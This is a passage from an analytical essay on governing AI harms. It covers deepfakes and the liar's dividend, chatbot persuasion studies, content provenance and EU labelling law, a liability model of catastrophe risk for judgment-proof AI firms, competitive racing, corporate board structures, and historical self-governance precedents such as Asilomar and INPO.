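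Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, explains the danger in terms of how much information a recording carries. Roughly, a video carries a lot of information if it would rarely exist unless the event had happened. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a mayor took a bribe, and a 50% chance that a video would turn up if the mayor did. If the chance of a video turning up were 0.5% for an innocent mayor, seeing one should raise the viewer's estimate of guilt to about 92%. If forgery raised that chance to 10%, the same video should raise the estimate to only about 36%. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis says that if fakes became cheap and easy to make, videos would be "no more probative, than a drawing."

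By the same calculation, a viewer who merely believes that fakes are that common will discount the video just as heavily, even if hardly anyone is making them. *Real Fakes*, a paper on online misinformation, points out that fakes can interfere with knowledge even when they leave a person's true beliefs in place, because a viewer who still believes a genuine video may no longer have good grounds for believing it.

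How much information would be lost is disputed. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, compares recordings with the signals animals send one another and concludes that fakes may raise the rate of false alarms but pose only a negligible threat. In the example, a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% would barely change the viewer's estimate. The two philosophers disagree partly about this rate, which neither has measured.

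In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that the fear that fakes will destroy shared trust is mistaken, as is the nostalgia behind it. In his view, people trusted recordings because they relied on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures in which professionals punished one another for cheating, not simply because a machine had made the recordings. Deceptive fakes break the rules of that practice, as do misleading edits and old footage with a false caption, so fakes make an already imperfect source somewhat worse.

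He supports this with a long history of forgery. In 1869, after a photographer who sold portraits of "spirits" went on trial, the *New York World* asked who could ever again trust a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert photographed actors in staged scenes, pasted the heads of Paris Commune members onto them, and sold the results as pictures of real atrocities. In the 1880s, American journalists used "fake" as a neutral word for adding color to a story, but by the late 1890s it was an insult. News photographers later built their professional reputation partly on not faking.

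This is an example of self-governance repairing trust, since Habgood-Coote credits professional norms rather than a statute. But the repair took decades, and the people who followed the norms had jobs and reputations to lose, unlike an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote also relied on the poor quality of fakes at the time, such as a 2022 video of Ukraine's president in which his head sat off-center on his neck. That part of his argument is weaker now, but the part about social practices does not depend on it.

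### Testing the liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron wrote that the dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about fakes. The tactic is older than convincing deepfakes. In 2017 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by casting doubt on true stories about them, in five online survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a real story about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a response invented by the researchers, which either stressed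 how hard it is to know what is true or accused the politician's opponents of a smear. The table shows how much each response raised support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations (a difference of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this field).

| Politician's response | Written story, four experiments pooled | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
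| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.17 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| My opponents are smearing me | 0.21 | No significant gain | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who read a false claim that the story was misinformation, the figure was 32% to 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. But people mostly kept trusting video, contrary to fears about deepfakes. The one exception came in the later experiment, just after the 2022 midterm elections. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. The elections, the growing awareness of deepfakes, or differences between the two samples might explain the exception.

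The remaining experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. It compared two lies, a claim of misinformation and a plain denial, with an apology. The claim of misinformation beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations and the plain denial did not significantly beat the apology, but the two lies did not differ significantly from each other. So a politician may gain about as much from a plain denial, which was possible long before AI. If so, AI adds little to the risk. But plain denials may work better now because people know about fakes, which the experiment could not test.

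Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much clearer effect for video. In early 2024 they recruited 182 people through German-language social media and a survey site, and showed them genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read the apology.

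Comparing the claim that the video was fake with an apology favors the claim, though, because the apology admits to being drunk at work. The study had no group in which the politician kept quiet or simply denied it. By the researchers' estimate, only about a sixth of the advantage came from participants believing the video had been manipulated. The rest may have come from the politician not confessing. People's uncertainty about the real footage may be more worrying. On a scale where 4 meant "undecided", viewers of one politician's video gave it an average of 4.1 for manipulation even after reading an apology that confirmed it was real.

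Schiff and colleagues did not find that a false claim of fakery lowered general trust in the media compared with silence, though they found a small drop compared with an apology. Grohmann and colleagues found no drop compared with an apology. One lie seems to help the politician who tells it without much affecting what else people believe. Rini asked whether hundreds of such lies would add up, which a single-session experiment cannot answer.

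### Fakes that work without fooling anyone

People are poor at spotting deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which participants did no better than chance and overestimated their ability. But people who fail to spot a fake may not be persuaded by it, and a fake can do damage even among people who recognize it as fake.

In 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake sex video of Chechnya's leader, Ramzan Kadyrov. "Everyone will know it's fake," the user wrote, but it would still ruin Kadyrov's reputation. Nobody seems to have made the video, but the reasoning was sound. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected forgery. Fact-checks did not fully undo the damage.

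Outside the laboratory, people seem to judge recordings more by political loyalty than by signs of fakery. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined how people in Sudan's civil war responded to a fake recording on social media. Many commenters rejected it, but mostly because they distrusted the person who had posted it or supported the person it attacked. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. The same loyalties would have led these people to reject a genuine recording too. The commenters were also not a representative sample of the country.

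AI is also only one way to make a misleading video. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) doubted that deepfakes were especially well suited to producing believable political falsehoods, and challenged both Rini and Fallis on what would follow from the spread of deepfakes. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler note in *Beyond Credibility* that crude edits and real clips in a false context are more common than deepfakes. They tested all three on 802 people, using the same politician and the same false message. Claims about marginal risk require this kind of comparison, but many warnings about deepfakes leave it out.

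The Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no clear sign that they had changed a result. Video generators have improved a great deal since then, so the finding is better evidence of how voters behave than of what they can detect.

There is some experimental evidence that seeing AI-made videos makes people doubt genuine ones. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed 100 people a series of short videos. Half the participants began with clips labeled as AI-made, while the others saw only videos made by people. When both groups then watched genuine clips, those who had started with AI clips doubted them more and were less confident in their judgments. The study was small and measured only immediate reactions, but it suggests that even accurately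 labeling one video as AI-made can make viewers more suspicious of the next.

Courts have already faced unproven claims that recordings were deepfakes. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad with a deepfake video of them vaping. Forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had manipulated the video, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested in 2023 that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge was not persuaded. A court can call the person who made a recording, compare it with other evidence and require someone to vouch for it under oath, which a voter scrolling on a phone usually cannot do.

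### Persuasion by chatbot

AI can also mislead people without forging anything. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and instructing it to use certain tactics made it up to 27% more effective. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the method that had worried people most, added little. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

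Another large study from 2025, *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around ten points, which is very large for political persuasion.

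The participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine, which most voters won't seek out. Changing someone's mind also isn't harmful in itself, since a chatbot that supplied true and relevant facts would be doing what a good newspaper does. The danger is that whoever controls a popular chatbot could bias millions of conversations at once without leaving a public forgery for journalists to expose. This is one of the few cases in which the "few" who might harm many could be the company that runs the chatbot, so its own promises would be particularly weak protection.

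### How far this resembles a weapon

Forged evidence comes closest to causing a sudden disaster when people have no time to check it. Chesney and Citron imagined someone releasing a fake recording of a candidate the day before an election. A similar crisis occurred in Gabon over a video that was probably genuine. In late 2018 President Ali Bongo, who had not been seen in public for months after a stroke, appeared in the video, and some opponents called it a deepfake. Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. The government's secrecy had already made people suspicious, so the episode is poor evidence that deepfakes bring down stable countries, but it shows that doubt can become dangerous within days.

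The loss of trust that Rini fears would be much slower and very hard to measure. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with, and any further decline could have many causes besides AI. Unlike a weapon's casualties, which investigators can count, a gradual loss of belief in recordings might go unnoticed until a society needed a recording as evidence.

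The damage to shared trust would probably also be reversible. The newspapers Habgood-Coote describes recovered from a period of widespread fakery. Even if people no longer trusted recordings more than other evidence, they could still check sources against one another, as they did before cameras. Waiting to see what goes wrong is therefore less reckless with fabricated evidence than with pathogens.

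But this harm is more than a nuisance, because the remedies for other harms depend on evidence. Courts need logs, emails and recordings that people accept as genuine to make a company pay for a dangerous product, and inspectors need them to establish what happened in a laboratory. If any defendant could plausibly call such records fake, investigations would take longer and more guilty parties would escape. Nobody has measured such an effect, and courts may be able to prevent it by authenticating evidence. Still, anyone who wants to rely on liability and public criticism to keep AI companies honest has a particular reason to worry about it.

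### Provenance and the Munich accord

Detection tools have to keep up with every new generator, so many companies prefer to prove that a recording is genuine. They do this with provenance, a verifiable record of where an image, recording or text came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), founded in 2021, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

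A camera or program that follows the standard computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and records when and how the file was made. It then signs both with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software can check the signature and compute the fingerprint again. If anyone has changed even one pixel without recording the change, the two fingerprints will differ. An editing program that follows the standard adds its own signed entry, so the file carries its history. An AI generator can use the same system to label its files as AI-generated.

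A valid signature does not rule out a staged scene or a camera pointed at a screen. Its absence also proves very little, because most cameras do not create signatures and a screenshot removes them. If viewers came to expect signatures, a genuine phone video of police violence might look suspicious without one, which would be a new form of the liar's dividend. Some companies also hide watermarks in the pixels or sound. These survive copying better, but a determined forger can often damage them or use an open-weight model that adds none.

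Chesney and Citron predicted that provenance systems would be of limited use until the dominant platforms adopted them and perhaps made them compulsory. Their prediction has held up well. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying C2PA credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The platforms had little to gain by doing more, and viewers don't benefit from the standard if the platform showing them a video discards its credentials.

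The best-known promise to do better is an accord on AI and elections that 20 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Others joined later. The companies promised to develop tools such as provenance and watermarking, to look for deceptive election content on their services and respond to it "appropriately", and to be open about their policies. They did not promise to remove such content. The accord ran only through 2024 and covered images, audio and video but not text, so it would not have applied to a persuasive chatbot.

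The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, had already published an essay on how to make false claims of fakery less rewarding for politicians. Its early 2025 review of the accord found that many signatories had reported useful steps, but that the reports were uneven and outsiders could not verify much of their content. The accord had required neither regular reports nor independent checks. The 2024 elections passed without the large number of deepfakes people had feared, but nobody knows how much the signatories contributed to that. Forgers may not have tried very hard, or voters may have been harder to persuade than people expected.

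### Labels required by law, and the free-speech objection

The European Union has made some of this compulsory. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that offer generators of synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though a film or satire may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Companies must also design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

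Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. For generators already on the market by then, EU legislators agreed in May to postpone the marking duty until December 2. It is therefore too early to say whether the law works better than the accord did. (Large platforms also have duties under a separate EU code on disinformation.)

Article 50 should help most with what companies control. Companies that make AI generators must now mark their output in Europe, so platforms will have more marks to read. But a private individual who makes a deepfake for personal reasons does not count as a professional user, and someone running an open-weight model at home can remove the marks. Labels also do little about fakes that damage a reputation without fooling anyone, and Wolf and colleagues' experiment suggests that labels may increase doubt about genuine videos. People can also find an argument convincing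 when they know it comes from a chatbot.

One objection to stronger laws is that governments should not decide what is true. Chesney and Citron took the danger of deepfakes very seriously but opposed a general ban, because it would cover harmless editing, art and parody, and prosecutors might enforce it mainly against people they disliked. A ban would probably also be unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court concluded in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Grohmann and colleagues add that authoritarian governments may use complaints about "fake news" to justify censorship, so a law against fabricated evidence could help powerful people suppress the truth.

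In September 2024, California enacted a law against deceptive deepfakes of candidates. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and within weeks a federal judge blocked most of the law. Narrower rules are more likely to survive in court. Chesney and Citron thought that governments could punish the impersonation of officials and fakes used for fraud, blackmail, perjury or defamation, because the law already treats those as harms whatever technology is used. But these rules may be hard to enforce, since the forger may be anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay damages. Chesney and Citron therefore considered making platforms liable for what they spread. That would be easier to enforce, but it would give platforms a reason to take down genuine videos whenever somebody powerful called them fake.

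## Do firms have enough reason to prevent harms larger than they can pay for?

A forger with no money has little to fear from a lawsuit, and a large company is in a similar position once the harm it might cause exceeds everything it owns. In the 1980s the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects the choice between liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and safety regulation, which requires them to take specific precautions beforehand.

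*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points. Two usually favor liability, because firms tend to know more about their own risks than officials do and liability incurs no court costs until somebody is hurt. The other two favor regulation, because some firms could not pay for the harm they cause and some would never be sued. Shavell thought existing practice fit this analysis fairly well, since the law leaves ordinary accidents mostly to liability and directly regulates many hazards to health and the environment.

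Frontier AI has features of both groups. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, and victims might struggle to trace the harm to a particular developer. The balance therefore depends on how badly these problems weaken liability.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an example in which different people could cause accidents costing anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator who cannot tell them apart has to set one standard for everyone, and the best one requires spending $86.12 on precautions. If each person has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than that standard. Combining liability with a lower standard of $70 works better still, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous people to spend more than the minimum. If each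 person has only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the $86.12 standard works better than liability alone, and adding liability to it has no further benefit.

### A company that can lose $1 trillion

The same reasoning can be applied to an AI company. Suppose it spends x on safety, and the probability of a catastrophic accident is p0·e^(−kx). Here p0 is the probability if it spends nothing, and k measures how well the spending works. (The figures in Shavell's example fit a curve of this shape.) If the company would lose L in an accident, it chooses x to minimize

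x + p0·e^(−kx)·L.

It stops spending when one more dollar would save exactly one dollar of expected loss. At that point k·L·p = 1, where p is the remaining probability of an accident, so

p = 1/(kL).

The starting risk p0 drops out. A company with a more dangerous model spends more, but stops at the same probability.

Suppose each $1 billion of spending divides the risk by e, or about 2.7. A company that can lose at most $1 trillion will accept a 0.1% probability of an accident. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, society would want the probability cut to 0.01%, which would take about $2.3 billion more. The table assumes a starting risk of 10%.

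| Harm from an accident | Probability best for society | Spending needed | Probability the company accepts | Its spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | $2.3 billion | 1% | $2.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | $4.6 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $6.9 billion | 0.1% | $4.6 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.001% | $9.2 billion | 0.1% | $4.6 billion |

The company's spending rises with the harm until the harm reaches $1 trillion, then levels off. In the $10 trillion case, spending the extra $2.3 billion would reduce society's expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion. But it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $0.9 billion, so the company has no financial reason to spend it.

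If ten such companies each accept a 0.1% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If the 0.1% is a yearly risk and all ten keep accepting it for a decade, the chance is about 9.5%. Companies will accept more risk if the harm is hard to trace. A company that expects courts to hold it responsible only half the time will accept a risk of 0.2%.

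Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that such a firm may take on projects it should leave alone. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The AI company facing a $10 trillion accident expects to bear $5.6 billion ($4.6 billion for safety and $1 billion in expected losses), so it will go ahead with a model that earns $7 billion. Even with ideal precautions, the total cost to everyone would be $7.9 billion. The model may still be worth building, since its users may gain much more than they pay, but the company would go ahead even if they gained nothing beyond what they paid. Safety rules do not fully solve this problem, because a firm that obeys them still does not pay for the remaining risk.

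### How much depends on the assumptions

The dollar figures are only illustrations. Nobody knows how much safety $1 billion buys, and spending more may hardly reduce some dangers. The model also assumes that the company knows the odds and cares only about its average financial result. A company that underestimates the danger will spend even less. But executives also have personal reasons to be careful, because they would have to live through a $10 trillion catastrophe like everyone else and might go to prison for it.

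The legal rule matters too. The example uses strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court would require. Shavell showed that this gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so can remove their liability entirely. With the curve used here, the company would take proper care against harms up to e times what it can lose, or about $2.7 trillion. Above that, it would be cheaper to be careless and risk bankruptcy. A negligence rule also requires courts to know what proper care is, and they have little basis for judging that for frontier models.

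Some economists have found that firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause may take too much care. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van ‘t Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) attributes this to care costing money, whereas Shavell's model treats care as effort. A firm can no longer lose in an accident the money it has already spent on care, so care effectively costs it less than the amount it spends. But this effect is negligible for a company with $1 trillion at stake and about $5 billion of safety spending, and the risk it accepts stays at almost exactly 0.1%.

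Some precautions, such as giving a new model to a few customers first, limit the size of an accident instead of its probability. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* shows that firms never take too much of this kind of care. In the example, a measure that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save the company nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way.

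This problem matters little for smaller harms because, as Trout points out, a firm with considerable assets runs into it only in large catastrophes. A wronged job applicant may find it hard to sue, but the vendor of the hiring tool can probably afford to pay. Trout reports strong evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts in environmental law, where losses can exceed what a firm owns.

### Competition

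The calculation so far counts only what the company spends on safety, but extra testing also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release to test it risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Suppose every dollar spent on safety also loses the company $4 in sales. Each dollar of safety spending then costs the company $5 in total, and it stops spending when the risk falls to 5/(kL), or 0.5%. Ten companies under the same pressure would together face a risk of nearly 5%.

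A company that slows down would lose fewer sales to its rivals if they slowed down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two firms would do this out of self-interest, without government enforcement. In the paper's model, each firm chooses a speed at each moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far their technology exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. In one stable outcome, evenly matched firms both pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. Pausing is easier to sustain when the hazard is greater, when safety research is faster, and when firms care more about the distant future.

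A technology that is more likely to cause a disaster gives even selfish firms more reason to slow down, which supports self-governance to some extent. But if a disaster would ruin a firm anyway, the firm has no further financial reason to slow down when the number of potential victims rises from one million to one hundred million. Racing can also remain a stable outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

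A slower pace is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, as Fudenberg and Koh found in a similar game summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This supports letting outside evaluators into AI companies, whether or not the law requires it, since a company that can see its rival pausing has less reason to rush.

People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. Their general attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. A laboratory game leaves out most of what a company's board would consider, but if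 the pattern holds, the most careful company's promises are a poor guide to what companies in third or fourth place will do.

### Developers who sign nothing

An agreement among the leading companies could remove much of the competitive pressure between them, but it would not bind developers who didn't join. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly shows how long one company's restraint can keep an ability from becoming widely available.

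That lag is now short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

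Public benchmarks may make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is, since developers can tune their models to those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The lag is measured from a closed model's public release. A company that keeps a model entirely to itself can hold an ability back for longer, unless a rival releases something similar.

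Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 largely because it was very good at writing exploits. On October 29, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. GLM 5.3 may not match Mythos Preview in everything, but the case suggests that defenders had about six or seven months before attackers could download a tool for some of the same work.

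A few months are useful if defenders can use them, for example to repair software. They are less useful in biology, where laboratory trials are slow. By the time a trial showed that a company was right to withhold a model, people might have been downloading an equivalent one for months.

Open-weight developers can show restraint too. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before the planned release of the weights. This is a good counterexample to the idea that only a few American companies care about misuse. But the account comes from Moonshot itself, and users can retrain a model once they have its weights. Restoring an ability reduced by training may be harder than removing safeguards, but the developer could not stop anyone from trying.

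### Boards with a public mission

One way to make a company consider more than its own losses is to put people in charge who care about everyone's. In the example, a board that cared about the whole $10 trillion would spend the extra $2.3 billion. Several AI companies have tried something like this. A nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity controlled OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a social purpose as well as profit, and a separate trust can appoint members of its board. DeepMind agreed to its sale to Google in 2014 on condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most advanced work.

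On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the events in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. By the next day, under pressure from investors and employees, the board reportedly wanted Altman back. On November 20, Microsoft, a major investor, announced that it would hire Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Altman was chief executive again by November 22. The new board kept only one of the directors who had removed him, and Altman later rejoined the board.

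The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people sometimes assume. The board never publicly said that Altman had done anything dangerous, and the staff who signed the letter rejected the claim that OpenAI was moving too fast. One source quoted at the time described a conflict between commercial ambition and the nonprofit mission. Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, they had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, because the employees and the main investor could take the company's most valuable asset, its people, elsewhere.

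Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who left OpenAI's board, argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments need to regulate (*AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*). Few other writers on the subject have seen that pressure from inside. But they were also on the losing side of the board's dispute, and one board's failure does not show that every such board will fail.

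Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar, gives reasons to expect the problem elsewhere. AI companies need enormous amounts of money, and investors usually want some control in return. Even a board completely independent of investors might drift from its mission, and hardly anyone could stop it. A contract cannot specify whom to hire as chief executive or when to put safety ahead of a product. Usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and they are too busy to watch closely. Tallarita suggests that companies publish much more about how they are run, and give outsiders both the power and a reason to enforce the mission. He admits that nobody may ever find a good way to give outsiders that power and reason.

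Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. That would stop a company from quietly abolishing the committee, but its members could still face the kind of pressure that OpenAI's directors faced.

### The race to the top

The best reply is that a company can profit from being careful long before any accident. Amodei (2026) describes how this happens, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs among customers and the media.

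Rewards for visible care avoid the main weakness of liability. A bankrupt company cannot lose any more, so the fear of a ruined reputation adds little to the fear of a ruinous lawsuit. Rewards have no such limit, and they arrive before any harm occurs, which makes safety cheaper. If every dollar spent on safety brings back r dollars in better staff and extra sales, the company in the example will accept a risk of (1 − r)/(kL). To bring that risk down from 0.1% to the 0.01% that society wants, recruits and customers would have to repay 90 cents of the last dollar spent (r = 0.9). If competition also cost the company $4 in lost sales for each dollar spent on safety, they would have to repay $4.90.

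AI developers can plausibly earn some reward for investing in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay its developer more for a safer one. In the model, competition among those businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety, which counters the idea that competition always undermines it.

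But the customers in that model pay to avoid their own losses. A bank will pay for an AI model that does not leak its clients' data, but it gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a pathogen. Customers are therefore likely to pay most for safety where they bear the harm themselves, and least where a few users could hurt millions of other people. Employees may care more about those people than customers do, which makes recruitment the more promising half of Amodei's argument. But in 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees used their bargaining power against the board that was supposed to protect the company's public mission.

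Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. No job candidate could have known about the gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers, for example, until the company disclosed it. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. Researchers could in principle check his claim by looking at whether rivals adopted particular practices soon after Anthropic did.

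Amodei does not rely on the race to the top alone. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a company does most to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he calls for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

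## When have other industries governed dangerous technology themselves?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities avoid ruining the resources they share, without private ownership or government orders. Standard economic reasoning predicts that villagers who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the whole value of an extra cow but bears only part of the loss of grass. Similarly, an AI company gains the whole reward for moving fast but bears only part of the risk. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people overused a shared resource but did much better once they could talk to each other, although game theory predicted that talking would make no difference.

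Talk is rarely enough outside the laboratory. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined cheats kept half the money. From many cases like this, Ostrom drew eight conditions under which shared rules tend to last. Four matter most here:

- Everyone knows who belongs to the group.
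- The people who monitor behavior are members themselves or answer to the members.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses.
- Outside governments recognize the group's right to make its own rules.

The other four are that members contribute in proportion to what they gain, that they can change the rules, that disputes are easy to settle, and that larger systems build on smaller ones.

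Most of Ostrom's cases were local, and the same people dealt with each other year after year. A simple calculation shows why repetition matters. Suppose a member would gain G by breaking a rule once, and the others would notice with probability d. If they notice, they stop cooperating, and the cheat loses V in every later year. If the member gives each year a weight w relative to the year before, the expected loss is

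d·V·(w + w² + w³ + …) = d·V·w/(1 − w).

Suppose G = 3, V = 1 and d = 0.5. A herder with w = 0.9 expects to lose 4.5 by cheating, so he is better off following the rule. If there is an even chance each year that the arrangement will collapse before the next, w falls to 0.45, the expected loss falls to about 0.4, and he is better off cheating. A fine of a little over 5 for anyone caught would make the rule worth following again, provided somebody is able to impose it.

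### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some feared they might accidentally make a dangerous microbe, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated hazard, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold.

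The voluntary pause lasted only about eight months, though people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. In his letter, Berg had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The NIH issued the guidelines in 1976. Universities set up biosafety committees to review experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene therapy without the required approval. He lost research grants and had to resign as a department head.

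The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many promised to follow them. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone and passed none.

No known disaster followed, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe. But this good result is only weak evidence that the same arrangement would have worked if the research had been as dangerous as people feared. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because few laboratories had mastered the technique, the scientists knew one another, most of the American scientists depended on the same funder, and there was not yet a product to sell.

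Asilomar's organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons program that would use genetic engineering. The meeting is therefore evidence about how well-meaning researchers can prevent accidents, but not about how to stop people who intend harm.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The fullest account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which the political scientist Joseph Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. The title refers to the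 companies' motive, which was the fear that after another bad accident at any plant, the public might demand that all of them close.

Every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States joined INPO. About every two years, INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other operators, to grade each plant. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn the grades at a closed meeting, in front of their peers. If a badly run plant doesn't improve, INPO can write to the company's board. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades, so a poor grade can cost an operator money. These graduated penalties are much like those Ostrom found in villages.

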